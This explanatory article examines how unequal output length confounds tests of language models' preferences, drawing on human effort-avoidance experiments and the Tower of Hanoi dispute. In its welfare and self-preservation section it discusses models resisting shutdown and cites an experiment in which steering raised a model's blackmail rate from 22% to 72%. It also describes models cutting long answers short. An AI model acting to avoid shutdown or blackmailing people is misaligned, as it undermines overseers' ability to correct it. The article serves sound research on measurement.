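# Output length as a confound in tests of what AI models prefer

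## What a preference test measures, and how unequal output gets in the way

In a preference test, researchers offer a language model options, record which ones it picks, and look for a stable pattern. Language models are programs that continue text, and chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. Some tests have the model choose between ordinary tasks, such as sorting a list of words or writing metaphors. Others measure what it would give up to avoid being shut down. "Preference" here means a stable tendency to choose some options over others, which a model can have whether or not it feels anything.

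Models read and write in tokens, units of text about as long as a short word or part of one. They produce tokens one at a time, each with a new round of computation. An option's output length is the number of tokens, including any written reasoning, that it requires the model to produce. Output lengths can differ widely within a single test. A business report may take several thousand tokens, while a polite refusal to write it may take twenty. A model that picks the refusal may dislike business reports, but it may also favor short answers on any topic or be unable to write a good report. Statisticians use the term confound for such a factor, which varies with the thing under study and can produce the same result on its own.

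### Stated and revealed preference

Preference tests usually use forced choices, in which the model must pick one of two options. A stated preference is what the model says it would choose when the answer has no consequences, while a revealed preference is what it chooses when it must then carry out the choice. Stated preferences are easy to collect because a prompt can describe two states of the world and ask for only "A" or "B". *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), the best-known study of this kind, used this method.

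Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that such answers have no consequences for the model. They point out that people's stated preferences differ systematically from their revealed ones, and that a model's may too. In their three experiments, 20 models from ten providers make forced choices between jobs, naming the chosen job on the first line of the reply and then doing it. They liken this to an incentive-compatible design in behavioural economics, where participants do best by choosing what they really want. The analogy is a little loose. People want money, but a job works as a stake only if the model cares which job it does, which is what the experiment sets out to discover.

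Giving the choice consequences also introduces the length problem. When the whole reply is one letter, both options require the same amount of output. When the model has to do the work, each option requires as much text as the work needs. Length may still affect one-letter tests, since a model that has learned to avoid long jobs might also avoid descriptions of them. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between the values models show in short-form and long-form output, so short answers can't simply stand in for longer behaviour.

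### One token to choose, many to carry out the choice

Even in a revealed-preference test, the model writes very little to make its choice. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, it writes a single letter, A or B, on the first line of its reply and then does the work. For one experiment, they took jobs from GDPval, a set of professional tasks from OpenAI, and cut off each reply at 300 tokens to save money. They argue that this does no harm because the model can't see the limit, so it chooses without knowing that the job will end early.

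The argument seems right. It implies that any tendency to avoid long output must come from what the model anticipates or from a habit learned in training, because the model has not written the long answer when it chooses and may never write it. The length the prompt announces, the length the model anticipates and the length it finally writes can all differ, and experimenters can directly observe only the first and last. Models that reason in writing before they answer complicate matters further, because they may estimate the size of a job, or do part of it, before they choose.

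### From choices to ratings

A single pick shows little, because the same model may pick differently on the next trial. Researchers therefore collect many picks across many pairs and fit a statistical model that gives each option one rating. The Bradley–Terry model does this with a simple rule. If option A has rating *a* and option B has rating *b*, then

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)).

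Equal ratings give a 50% chance of picking A, a gap of 1 in A's favor gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Equivalently, the log-odds equal *a* − *b*, where the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of picking A divided by the chance of picking B. The fitting procedure looks for the ratings that make the observed picks most probable. Only gaps between ratings matter, so researchers can set one option's rating to zero. If that option is an opt-out, which lets the model do nothing or end the conversation, every other rating measures how far a task stands above or below opting out. Wang and colleagues convert their ratings into Elo points, the scale used in chess, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

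An option's rating reflects everything that made it win or lose. If one task always involves 2,000 tokens of output and another 50, the gap between their ratings includes any effect of length, and running more trials will not remove it.

Position bias, a tendency to choose the option shown first, or second, whatever it contains, is easier to deal with. Wang and colleagues add a constant to the equation for the first option and estimate it along with the ratings. On the GDPval tasks, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first option by 964 Elo points, which amounts to odds of about 257 to 1 between two equally good jobs. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 favoured the second by 639 points. Sonnet 4.6 favoured the second option when the options were questions from Quora, but the first when they were GDPval jobs. Models that reason before they answer had weaker biases on average, about 100 points on the GDPval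 jobs compared with 417 for the rest.

Random or alternating order stops position bias from helping any one option, but a strong bias still pulls the result toward 50%. An option with a value advantage of 1 in log-odds should win 73% of trials. If the chooser has Llama's 964-point lean toward whichever option comes first, that option wins almost every time when it stands first and about 1% of the time when it stands second. Its overall win rate is then roughly 50%, which looks like indifference. Tests should therefore estimate the bias explicitly as well as shuffle the order.

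### Why researchers attach a price

A consistent preference can still be weak. Someone who chooses tea over coffee every morning may switch for a small discount on coffee. To measure how strong a preference is, researchers attach a penalty to the favoured option and see whether it is still chosen. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, borrow this idea from animal welfare science, where experimenters study how flexibly animals balance competing needs. If a chooser still takes A despite a penalty, it must value A over B by at least the size of that penalty. The experimenter can increase the penalty until the chooser switches to B, and the size of the penalty at that point measures how much more the chooser values A.

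All of this assumes that the model minds producing extra output. Many tests use penalties that the prompt only describes, such as lost points or threatened deletion, whereas the model really does produce the output. Whether it minds doing so is an open empirical question. If it doesn't mind, its willingness to write 2,000 extra tokens to get an option shows nothing about how strongly it prefers that option. If it minds a great deal, it may refuse to write them and still strongly prefer the option it gave up.

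Training could push a model towards longer or shorter output. A length penalty in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that works by reward, might make a model averse to long output. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) sets up an experiment on whether such a penalty drives a model towards the shorter of two equivalent phrasings regardless of context. According to *One Bias After Another* (2026), reward models, the programs that score answers during training, differ in how they treat length. DeBERTa favours wordy answers, while state-of-the-art reward models can overcorrect and penalise them.

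Models also often use more tokens than a task needs. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) compares runs of the same tasks at different effort settings, which control how much a model reasons, and finds that high settings use far more tokens even where a low setting succeeds. This is evidence about how models carry out a task, and only weak evidence about which task they would pick. Still, it is a reason not to assume effort minimisation, a tendency to pick whichever option needs less output, regardless of content.

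### Five explanations of one choice

In a hypothetical test, a model can either accept shutdown or keep itself running by writing a report, which takes 2,000 more tokens. Over many trials, the model keeps itself running 30% of the time.

The most direct reading of the 30% is that it reflects how the model values the two outcomes. On this reading, the model mildly prefers shutdown, perhaps because training taught it to defer to human control, and the length of the report doesn't affect its choice. Effort minimisation would produce the same 30% in a model with no view about shutdown, because the report is long and the alternative is short.

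A competence confound is a result that looks like preference but is due to what the model can or cannot do. Here, the model might avoid the report because it expects to do it badly. This explanation is hard to distinguish from effort minimisation because longer tasks are usually also harder. Testing the two separately requires unusual tasks, such as copying out a long list, which is easy, or solving a research problem with a one-line answer, which is hard. Researchers sometimes try to rule out incompetence by checking that models finish the task. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI agents consider animal welfare without a reminder, reports completion rates of 87 to 100% and concludes that it measures choices and not failures of capability. That check is useful, but a model's success on the option it chose doesn't show how it would have done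 on the one it turned down.

A model may also choose whatever the prompt seems to ask for, as the same benchmark illustrates. Its designers made the harmful option the closest match to the user's request, and nine of ten frontier models chose the humane options less often than chance. The designers attribute this to the harmful option's relevance to the request. Such a choice need not express any attitude to animals. Likewise, in the shutdown case, a model may take the question as a test of obedience and give the obedient answer. Tagliabue and Dung explicitly assume that choices do not merely reflect a tendency to please people or developers' safeguards.

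Measured preferences depend a good deal on the prompt. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) asked eight models about 15 outcomes, including shutdown, using five prompt formats. Of the variation in preferences between models, 87.6% was specific to particular combinations of model, format and outcome, and 12.4% would persist if the format changed. These figures come from five models, because the other three gave too few usable answers for the main analysis. A prompt can also change the character that a model plays. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) prompted a model to adopt an evil persona, and its task ratings correlated slightly negatively with those of the ordinary assistant.

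Position bias is the last of the five. If the shutdown option is always listed first, a tendency to pick the first option is enough to produce the 30%.

These explanations all fit the original result, but they predict different results when the experimenter changes the output lengths. The table shows what each one predicts, assuming no other explanation applies.

| Explanation | If both options need equal output | If the report grows longer | What else would change the choice |
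|---|---|---|---|
| The model values the outcome | Stays at 30% | Stays at 30% | Different stakes |
| Effort minimisation | Rises to 50% | Falls | Nothing except length |
| Competence confound | Rises only if the report also becomes easier | Falls only if the report also becomes harder | An easier task of the same length |
| Following the prompt | Stays at 30%, unless the new wording gives a different hint | Same | A rewording with the same lengths and stakes |
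| Position bias | Stays at 30% | Stays at 30% | The opposite order |

Real choices may combine all five, so an experimenter who changes only the length learns how much length matters but still has to vary difficulty, wording and order. Length is also hard to change alone, because asking for 160 items instead of 80 changes the prompt too, and a model may respond to how the request is described rather than to the amount of output.

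### A simple choice model

A small extension of the Bradley–Terry rule shows why unequal output is so troublesome. Setting position bias, competence and wording aside, let

log-odds of choosing A = (value of A − value of B) − λ × (extra output of A, in thousands of tokens).

The number λ (lambda) measures how much each extra thousand tokens lowers the log-odds. If λ is zero, the model ignores length. A positive λ means the model minimises effort, and a negative λ means it favours long answers, which is plausible given the mixed evidence about reward models.

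In the invented case, A is staying in operation and its extra output is 2 thousand tokens. A choice rate of 30% corresponds to log-odds of about −0.85, so the equation is −0.85 = value difference − 2λ. Because it has two unknowns, it has infinitely many solutions. Three of them appear below, with what each predicts at other lengths.

| Value difference | λ | Report 2,000 tokens longer | Equal output | Report 4,000 tokens longer |
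|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (indifferent to shutdown) | 0.42 | 30% | 50% | 16% |
| +2 (prefers to keep running) | 1.42 | 30% | 88% | 2% |
| −0.85 (prefers shutdown) | 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The model in the middle row strongly prefers its own continuation, and the model in the bottom row has a preference against it, yet they behave identically in the original test. Ten thousand more trials would estimate the 30% to within a fraction of a point but would not rule out any of the three rows. A second condition with a different length gap would distinguish them. The most direct remedy is to match length, so that both options require about the same output. The λ term then drops out, and the choice rate depends only on the value difference.

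The equation is deliberately simple. It treats every token as equally off-putting, whereas Wang and colleagues use the logarithm of length in their fits. It also uses the same λ for every kind of work, which may be wrong, because they find that models choose the shorter version more often for repetitive tasks than for creative ones at the same output length, a pattern they call tedium aversion. A fear of failure that grows with the length of the task would also look exactly like a positive λ, so a good estimate of λ shows that length affects the choice but not why.

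### Welfare and self-preservation

Much of the interest in these tests comes from the study of AI welfare, the question of whether things can go well or badly for an AI system in its own right. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) argue that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious or robustly agentic in the near future, and that companies should start to prepare. Tagliabue and Dung point out that many theories of welfare hold that a being tends to be better off when it gets what it prefers, so measuring preferences could be an indirect way to measure welfare. They leave open whether today's models have any welfare.

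Some decisions already rely on such measurements. Hung cites Anthropic's promise to question its models about their retirement, and the ability of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to end a distressing conversation. Ending a conversation takes almost no output, so a model with a large λ would often do so for reasons unrelated to distress. A company that treated every exit as a complaint would then protect the model from conversations it doesn't object to. The company could also miss real objections, because a model may go along with something it objects to when objecting takes more text than complying.

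Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) make a bolder claim in *AI Wellbeing*, where they build measures of "functional pleasure and pain" partly from forced choices about which past conversation made the model happier. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, replies that present methods do not adequately distinguish states that play the role of pleasure and pain from preferences, value judgments and role-play. For choices that lead to work, the length confound raises the earlier question of whether the model had a preference at all.

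Safety researchers test for self-preservation whether or not they think a system has welfare, because a system that acts to prevent its own shutdown would be hard to correct. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) doubt that a model's goals, the usual explanation, fully explain such behaviour. They cite experiments in which researchers at Anthropic adjusted a model's internal activity towards a pattern associated with desperation. The rate at which the model resorted to blackmail rose from 22% to 72%, although, on their reading, neither its goals nor its grasp of the situation had changed. If they are right, even the value term in the choice model can shift with the AI's internal state.

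Output length can make a model look more or less inclined to preserve itself than it is. The 30% in the invented case could falsely reassure a developer. If the middle row of the table is correct, the model would keep itself running in 88% of trials once survival took no more text than shutdown, and in a real deployment survival might take a single short command. If accepting shutdown were instead the long option, because the model first had to write 2,000 tokens of handover notes, the model in the top row would keep itself running in 70% of trials despite having no preference either way.

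## How psychologists separated effort avoidance from fear of error in people

Psychologists face the same difficulty separating effort from competence when they study people. Hard tasks usually take longer and lead to more mistakes, so someone who picks the easy task may want to save effort, save time or avoid mistakes. In 1943 Clark Hull proposed a "law of less work", under which an animal gradually learns to take the less laborious of two actions that bring the same reward. Experiments supported the law for physical work, and many writers assumed that it held for thinking too. Kool, McGuire and colleagues could find no direct test of that assumption, so they designed one, which they reported in *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand* (2010).

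### The demand selection task

In the demand selection task, a person repeatedly chooses between two options that require different amounts of mental control. In the first version, 43 people saw two face-down decks of cards on a screen. On each of 500 turns, they drew a card from either deck. Each card showed a number in blue or purple. If the number was blue, they had to say whether it was less than five, and if it was purple, whether it was even. In the easy deck, the colour matched the previous card's 90% of the time, so people could mostly keep applying the same rule. In the hard deck it matched only 10% of the time, so they had to switch rules on nearly every card. The experimenters did not mention this difference. They told people to choose freely, and to favour one deck if it began to seem preferable.

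On average, people drew from the easy deck 68% of the time, and 36 of the 43 (84%) drew from it more often than from the hard one. Every card in both decks required a spoken "yes" or "no", so the length of the answer can't explain the choice. Later studies repeat the result. In *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance* (2019), for example, 811 people chose the easy option 65% of the time.

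### Time, errors and other explanations

People answer easy cards faster, so they might have chosen those cards to finish the session sooner. Kool and colleagues therefore told participants that they would work for a fixed hour at their own pace. In two later experiments, people worked in timed five-minute runs, which no choice could shorten, and still favoured the easy option.

Errors were harder to rule out as an explanation. In the card experiment, people got 2.6% of hard-deck cards wrong and 1.7% of easy-deck cards. Fourteen people made proportionally more errors on the easy deck, so they should have preferred the hard one if they were trying to avoid errors. They chose the easy deck 80% of the time, and 13 of the 14 favoured it. This check is weaker than it looks because chance can decide who belongs to the group. At the usual rate, someone who draws from the hard deck only 100 times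 will make two or three errors there, so a little luck can put them in the group. People who avoid the hard deck are the most likely to be included this way because they draw from it least.

Two other experiments give better evidence. In the second, people picked an option for a block of six trials at a time. They picked the same option again 73% of the time after a block without errors and 72% after a block with an error, so a recent error did not make them switch. In the fourth, the hard option was subtraction with carrying and the easy option was subtraction without it. When the researchers counted only the choices each person made before the first error in a round, people still chose the easy option 62% of the time, compared with 73% overall. Errors may explain the difference, but people may also have needed time to learn which option was easier.

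The researchers also addressed three smaller concerns. Participants might have guessed what the experimenters wanted, but 12 people in the first experiment said they noticed no difference between the decks, and they chose the easy one 71% of the time. Participants who liked one of the two rules could have used the easy deck to stay on it. In a follow-up that removed this possibility, eight people chose the easy deck 78% of the time. People might also have liked a deck's colour or position, so from the third experiment on, the symbols and their positions changed every round. None of the 37 people in the third experiment leaned strongly toward the hard option, compared with six of the 67 in the first two.

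| Experiment | People | What made the hard option hard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | Frequent changes of rule | Easy option chosen 68% of the time |
| 2 | 24 | Five changes of rule per block instead of one | 64% |
| 3 | 12 and 25 | Frequent changes of rule, with new symbols each round | 67% and 61% |
| 4 | 16 | Carrying in subtraction | 73% |
| 5 | 19 | Frequent changes of rule, with new symbols each round | 67% |
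| 6A | 62 or 84 (the paper's figures conflict) | A change of strategy in mid-game | Slower strategy kept in 43% of cases, against 34% at the start of a game |
| 6B | 51 | The same, with pay for each finished game | 32%, against 30% |

The first five experiments left open the possibility that people were simply trying to reach each goal as fast as possible, because the easy option was always quicker per trial. Experiment 6A put speed and ease in conflict. Players saw a board of 88 cells, some filled, and won by either filling or clearing all of it, four cells per key press. The colour of the pieces, which changed at random, determined which key added pieces and which removed them. A player who switched from filling to clearing had to reverse the whole rule, and the first key press after a switch took about 0.4 seconds longer.

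In most games, the number of pieces on the board changed once, without warning. A player who had been filling the board might now find it nearly empty, which made clearing it the quickest way to win. Players kept to their original strategy in 43% of such cases, even though it was now slower. At the start of a game, when they had no strategy to abandon, they picked the slower one only 34% of the time. They gave up some speed to avoid a mental switch.

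Habit might also explain this, because players had just practised one set of key presses. In experiment 6B, the researchers paid one or ten cents per finished game, and the gap shrank to two percentage points (32% against 30%), too small to distinguish from zero. They argue that pay would not remove a habit but could outweigh a dislike of effort. That is plausible, although pay may also have made people concentrate hard enough to override the habit.

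No single experiment applied all of these controls at once. Kool and colleagues rightly claim only that error avoidance, time saving and faster progress do not fully explain the choices.

### Where effort and competence stay entangled

In the fifth experiment, people first practised switching rules without choosing between decks. The more switching slowed them, the more they tended to avoid it later (a correlation of 0.54). A task takes more effort for someone who is worse at it, so competence can affect choices through effort as well as through fear of failure. *The roles of intrinsic motivation and capability-related factors in cognitive effort-based decision-making* (2024) took each person's skill into account. In its first two experiments, people were fairly indifferent between two levels of difficulty, but the levels were close together, which may be enough to explain the result.

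People may also judge effort partly by the mistakes they expect to make. In *Anticipating Cognitive Effort*, Dunn, Inzlicht and Risko asked people to compare reading aloud one word rotated by 110 degrees with reading two upright words. The rotated word causes more errors, while the pair takes longer. In three experiments, people expected the error-prone option to take more effort, and their effort judgments tracked expected errors much more closely than expected time. In a fourth, where the same people made every judgment, expected errors and expected time predicted expected effort about equally well. Participants were judging tasks rather than choosing between them, but the results suggest that effort and fear of error are not wholly separate even in people's own estimates.

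### People who don't notice the difference

Many people appear indifferent in the demand selection task. Nine of the 16 people in Kool's fourth experiment and 12 of the 19 in the fifth showed no statistically reliable preference. Juvina, Nador and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring individual differences in cognitive effort avoidance*, suspected that many such people had never noticed which option was harder. They ran three studies with 114 students. In the first, they didn't mention a difference between the options. In the second, they told students to explore until they understood the difference and then settle on one option. In the third, they also said what kind of difference to look for, but not which option was harder. Reliable avoidance of the harder option became more common with each study. The later instructions also told students to settle on an option, so noticing the difference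 may not explain the whole increase.

Of the 26 students who said they had noticed the difference, 20 (77%) reliably avoided the harder option, compared with 17 (37%) of the 46 who had not noticed. People can evidently avoid effort without being able to say what they are avoiding, but a choice rate near 50% may mean only that the chooser missed the difference. The 811-person study found, surprisingly, that people with higher IQs avoided the harder option more, perhaps because they were quicker to notice the difference.

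Juvina and colleagues propose a new score that combines how late a person starts consistently favoring one option with how often they then pick the hard one. They reason that spotting the difference between the options is itself hard work, so people who never spot it are avoiding effort. Unlike the old score, the new one correlates in the expected direction with a questionnaire on how much people enjoy thinking. But it assumes that people who never settle on an option have failed to spot the difference, which ought to be tested. Someone who sees the difference and doesn't care about it will also never settle, and the score counts that person as avoiding effort.

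### When the alternative is doing nothing

In *Do Humans Prefer Cognitive Effort Over Doing Nothing?*, Wu, Ferguson and Inzlicht used 12 studies with 1,225 people to test whether people avoid effort when they could do nothing instead. In a pilot, people chose between adding 1 and adding 3 to each digit of a four-digit string, and they picked the harder sum only 39% of the time. When the researchers replaced the easier sum with a blank screen and the words "do nothing", people picked the same hard sum 60% of the time in one study and 58% in another. If people were avoiding effort, they should have picked it less often than in the pilot. Each option was set to last ten seconds, so neither saved time.

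Across the 12 studies, people chose effort more often than chance in six, about as often as chance in four and less often in two. They were indifferent to the simplest sums or slightly avoided them. They preferred naming the colours of printed words to watching a computer do it, by 63% to 37% in one study and 67% to 33% in another. The pooled results show a slight preference for effort. That preference disappears when the analysis includes the many people whom the researchers had excluded, mostly for admitting that they had done something else during the session, but even then people did not prefer doing nothing.

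The likely reason is boredom, since people in nearly every study rated doing nothing as clearly more boring than the task. The preference for effort also faded with repetition. In a laboratory study, people chose the colour-naming task about half the time over the first 40 trials, but only 40% of the time over all 100, though the task ran slightly longer than doing nothing, which may have contributed. Doing nothing is therefore unpleasant in itself for people, and how unpleasant it is changes during a session. Any test that treats a model's opt-out as a neutral zero may have the same problem.

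### Effort discounting

*What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?* (Westbrook, Kester and Braver, 2013) used a method called effort discounting to put a dollar price on mental effort. Participants did the N-back task, in which they saw letters one at a time and said whether each matched the one *N* places earlier. This is easy when *N* = 1, but when *N* = 4 they had to keep updating four letters in memory.

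After practising each level, people chose between repeating the 1-back for $1.00 and doing a harder level for $2.00. If they chose the easy task, its pay fell by 50 cents, and if they chose the hard one, the easy task's pay rose by 50 cents. Each later adjustment was half the size of the one before. For example, if someone chose the easy task first and the hard task the next five times, the easy task's pay would go from $1.00 to $0.50, then $0.75, $0.88, $0.94, $0.97 and finally $0.98. The researchers took the figure after six choices as the indifference point, the pay at which the two offers are equally attractive. The gap between it and $2.00 is the extra pay the person needs to find the harder level as attractive as the 1-back.

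On average, 25 younger adults would give up $1.02 to avoid the 4-back (an indifference point of $0.98), and 25 older adults would give up $1.60 (an indifference point of $0.40). These were revealed preferences, because the researchers picked one of each person's choices at random and had the person repeat the chosen task for the money.

Every level of the task also lasted equally long, and pay depended on sustained effort, not correct answers. People did perform worse as *N* rose, but each increase in *N* still lowered the value they placed on the task after a statistical adjustment for accuracy and speed. Older adults also valued the 3-back less than younger adults valued the 4-back, though the two groups were about equally accurate on those tasks.

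A second experiment with 33 people found that the price of effort depends on the stakes. They treated a $1 offer for the 3-back as worth $0.60 and a $5 offer as worth $3.07, so the price of the same effort rose from $0.40 to $1.93. An experimenter therefore can't assume, as the simple choice model for output length does, that effort lowers an option's value by the same amount at high stakes as at low ones. Westbrook and colleagues acknowledge that participants could not choose the harder task for less money, so the method could not detect someone who found the 1-back dull and would have paid to avoid it.

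### Using these controls with language models

Most of these controls can be adapted directly for models. Researchers can fix the total amount of output instead of the session length. As in the card task, they can require one-word answers so that difficulty changes while the visible output stays the same length, although they would also need to match any written reasoning. To check for fear of error, they can measure the model's success rate on both options and see whether its choices follow it. Asking the model beforehand which option is longer would show whether it has noticed the difference. If researchers offer rewards, the reward for one option should be able to fall below the other's as well as rise above it.

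The interpretation of these human studies also assumes that effort feels burdensome to the chooser, which may not be true of models. There is separate evidence for this in people. Westbrook's younger adults rated their effort at 6.7 out of 21 for the 1-back and 15.5 for the 4-back. McGuire and Botvinick (2010), in *Prefrontal cortex, cognitive control, and the registration of decision costs*, used brain scans to link a region at the front of the brain to registering this burden. Wu and colleagues adopt a theory of why effort should feel bad: people can control only a few mental processes at once, so working on one task means giving up whatever else they could be doing, and the unpleasant feeling keeps them from using that capacity carelessly.

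A model that writes a long reply in a preference test usually gives up no other task by doing so, and the operator pays for the extra computation and electricity. People can also learn during an experiment that an option is tiring. In Kool's second experiment, they showed no preference in the first five minutes and a strong one by the third run. A model that is given each choice in a new conversation has no such experience to draw on. To test whether it still avoids long output, researchers can offer it two versions of a task that differ only in output length.

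## When a model stops short of a long answer: unable or unwilling

A dispute that began in June 2025 shows how hard it is to tell whether a model is unable or unwilling to finish a long answer, even when it has no shorter task to switch to.

The dispute is mainly about the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks on the first, largest at the bottom. The player must rebuild the stack on the third peg, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, the player moves the top *n* − 1 out of the way, moves the largest, and moves the others back on top of it. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so *n* disks need at least 2^*n* − 1 moves. Ten disks need 1,023 moves and 15 need 32,767. If each written move takes about ten tokens, the 10-disk list takes about 10,000 tokens and the 15-disk list about 330,000.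 The rule for finding the next move stays simple, so extra disks mostly make the answer longer, though the player also has more disks to keep track of.

### What happened as the puzzles grew

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), an Apple study, tested this puzzle and three others on models that reason in writing before they answer, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. The researchers enlarged each puzzle in steps, took 25 samples per model at each size and checked every move with a simulator. One illegal move made the whole answer wrong. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens.

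On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude was almost perfect with five disks. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and with a few more they got nothing right. Their written reasoning grew with the puzzle until about the point where accuracy collapsed, then got shorter, although they mostly had plenty of tokens left. This shortening was most pronounced in o3-mini and milder in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues interpret it as a limit on how far the models' reasoning can scale, but it also looks a lot like giving up.

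The position of the errors suggests inability. In the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, the first illegal move typically came within about the first 100 of the 1,023 moves required. A model that could solve the puzzle but was unwilling to write out every move would stop early, and the moves it did write would be legal.

The researchers also put a procedure for solving the puzzle in the prompt, and the models still failed at about the same puzzle size. Shojaee and colleagues conclude that the models have trouble carrying out steps as well as finding them. That seems fair for the Tower of Hanoi. They report the same result for Checker Jumping, in which the player swaps two rows of checkers, but the procedure for that puzzle tries every available move and backs out of dead ends. Following it still requires a long search, so the models' failure to benefit from it is weaker evidence for the conclusion.

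### Did the models choose to stop?

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by Anthropic's Claude Opus, argued that the apparent failures came from limits on output. It cited another person's attempt to repeat the experiment, in which a model broke off its list by writing "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". A grader that checks only for a complete list can't distinguish this from a failure to find the solution.

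Lawsen then asked several models for a short Lua program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen acknowledges that there were too few trials for firm statistics. The test suggests that the models have learned the method, but a model might only have memorised the program, a standard exercise. Someone who can write the program may still slip when working through a thousand moves by hand. The test therefore doesn't show whether a model that fails to write the list is unable or unwilling to do so.

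Both sides had made mistakes. Another of Apple's puzzles, River Crossing, asks the player to ferry pairs of actors and agents across a river without leaving an actor with someone else's agent. If the boat holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but the original study counted these cases as failures. Shojaee and colleagues later restricted the analysis to fewer than six pairs. They also dropped Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, whose lists of moves might not have fit in the token budget.

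In the first version, Lawsen assumed that models rewrite the whole list at every step of their reasoning, which would exhaust a 64,000-token budget at six or seven disks and explain the collapse. Commenters pointed out that models go straight to the final list. Lawsen also claimed to use five tokens per move, but the formulas used ten. At that rate, a 12-disk list takes about 41,000 tokens and fits within the budget. Lawsen now accepts that most models failed well before any real limit, but suggests that they misjudge how many tokens they have left and stop too soon. That may explain why models abbreviate lists, but it doesn't explain why they make illegal moves.

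Follow-up studies tested the role of output limits more directly. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) gave models 30,000 tokens for the Tower of Hanoi. No answer reached the limit, and the paper concludes that token limits were not the main constraint.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) removed the need for a long answer by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. Over ten trials at each size, the model still had difficulty at around eight disks. The tokens it used per request also fell once the puzzle became too hard. This is the best evidence in the dispute that output length wasn't the only cause. It doesn't fully rule out unwillingness, because it was still clear from the task that the whole puzzle was large.

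Performance got worse when two copies of the model took turns, with problems starting at four disks. In most trials, the copies made no illegal moves but went back and forth without reaching a solution, and they kept using large numbers of tokens. A model can evidently fail at this puzzle without reducing its effort.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable cases of River Crossing. Gemini reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where solutions are shorter but far fewer sequences of moves work. It also used the most tokens on these cases.

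### How small errors add up

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, offer a simpler explanation for the collapse. They distinguish planning, which means deciding what steps to take, from execution, which means carrying them out. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, never corrects a mistake and is equally reliable throughout, it completes *t* steps without error with probability *p*^*t*. The longest task that it completes with success rate *s* is then

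*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*).

A model with 99% accuracy per step succeeds half the time on a task of about 69 steps, which rises to about 693 steps at 99.9% accuracy. The table applies the same calculation to the Tower of Hanoi, assuming ten tokens per move.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Flawless list at 99% accuracy per move | At 99.9% | At 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
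| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | almost 0 | 2% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 4% |

A model that gets 99% of moves right would seem to fail abruptly between five and ten disks, even though neither its accuracy on each move nor its willingness to write had changed.

The rule is too simple to explain everything. With a constant error rate, the first mistake should come about equally far into any long list, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks and got past move 100 with ten. The errors also don't come mainly from the randomness with which models normally pick each token. With that randomness on, DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles, and its accuracy collapsed at nine disks. When Shojaee and colleagues turned the randomness off, its accuracy collapsed at eight.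 The rule also doesn't explain why written reasoning gets shorter.

To measure execution alone, Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then a list of words whose numbers they had to add up. The list was the plan, so the models only had to work out the sum. Without written reasoning, even large models such as DeepSeek-V3 couldn't handle more than about six words at once. With it, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps at 80% accuracy or better, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The final answer is a single number, so a reluctance to write long answers can't explain these differences, although a reluctance to write long reasoning might. If every step had the same chance of error and a Tower of Hanoi move were as easy as one addition, GPT-5's score would imply a 90% chance of listing every move correctly for ten disks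 and about 3% for 15.

### Later models and unfinished lists

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, repeated the exercise with nine puzzles and newer models, including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. All of the models solved the two easiest levels of the Tower of Hanoi, but by the fourth level all except Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 had collapsed. GPT-5 Pro, one of those that collapsed, had a perfect record through the sixth level of a logic puzzle whose answer is a set of true or false values. This suggests that long lists cause a particular problem, but the puzzles differ in many other ways.

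Utsho and colleagues treat abrupt collapse as a sign that models rely on shallow patterns instead of following an algorithm. That inference is weak, because their own formula for success over many steps implies that small independent errors would also produce an abrupt collapse. Their scoring is more useful here, because it separates a "fail", where a model gives a complete answer that breaks the rules, from a "collapse", where it gives no complete, readable answer within its budget. The Tower of Hanoi result therefore suggests that most of the models didn't deliver a usable list. But a "collapse" could mean that the model stopped on purpose, ran out of tokens or got the format wrong.

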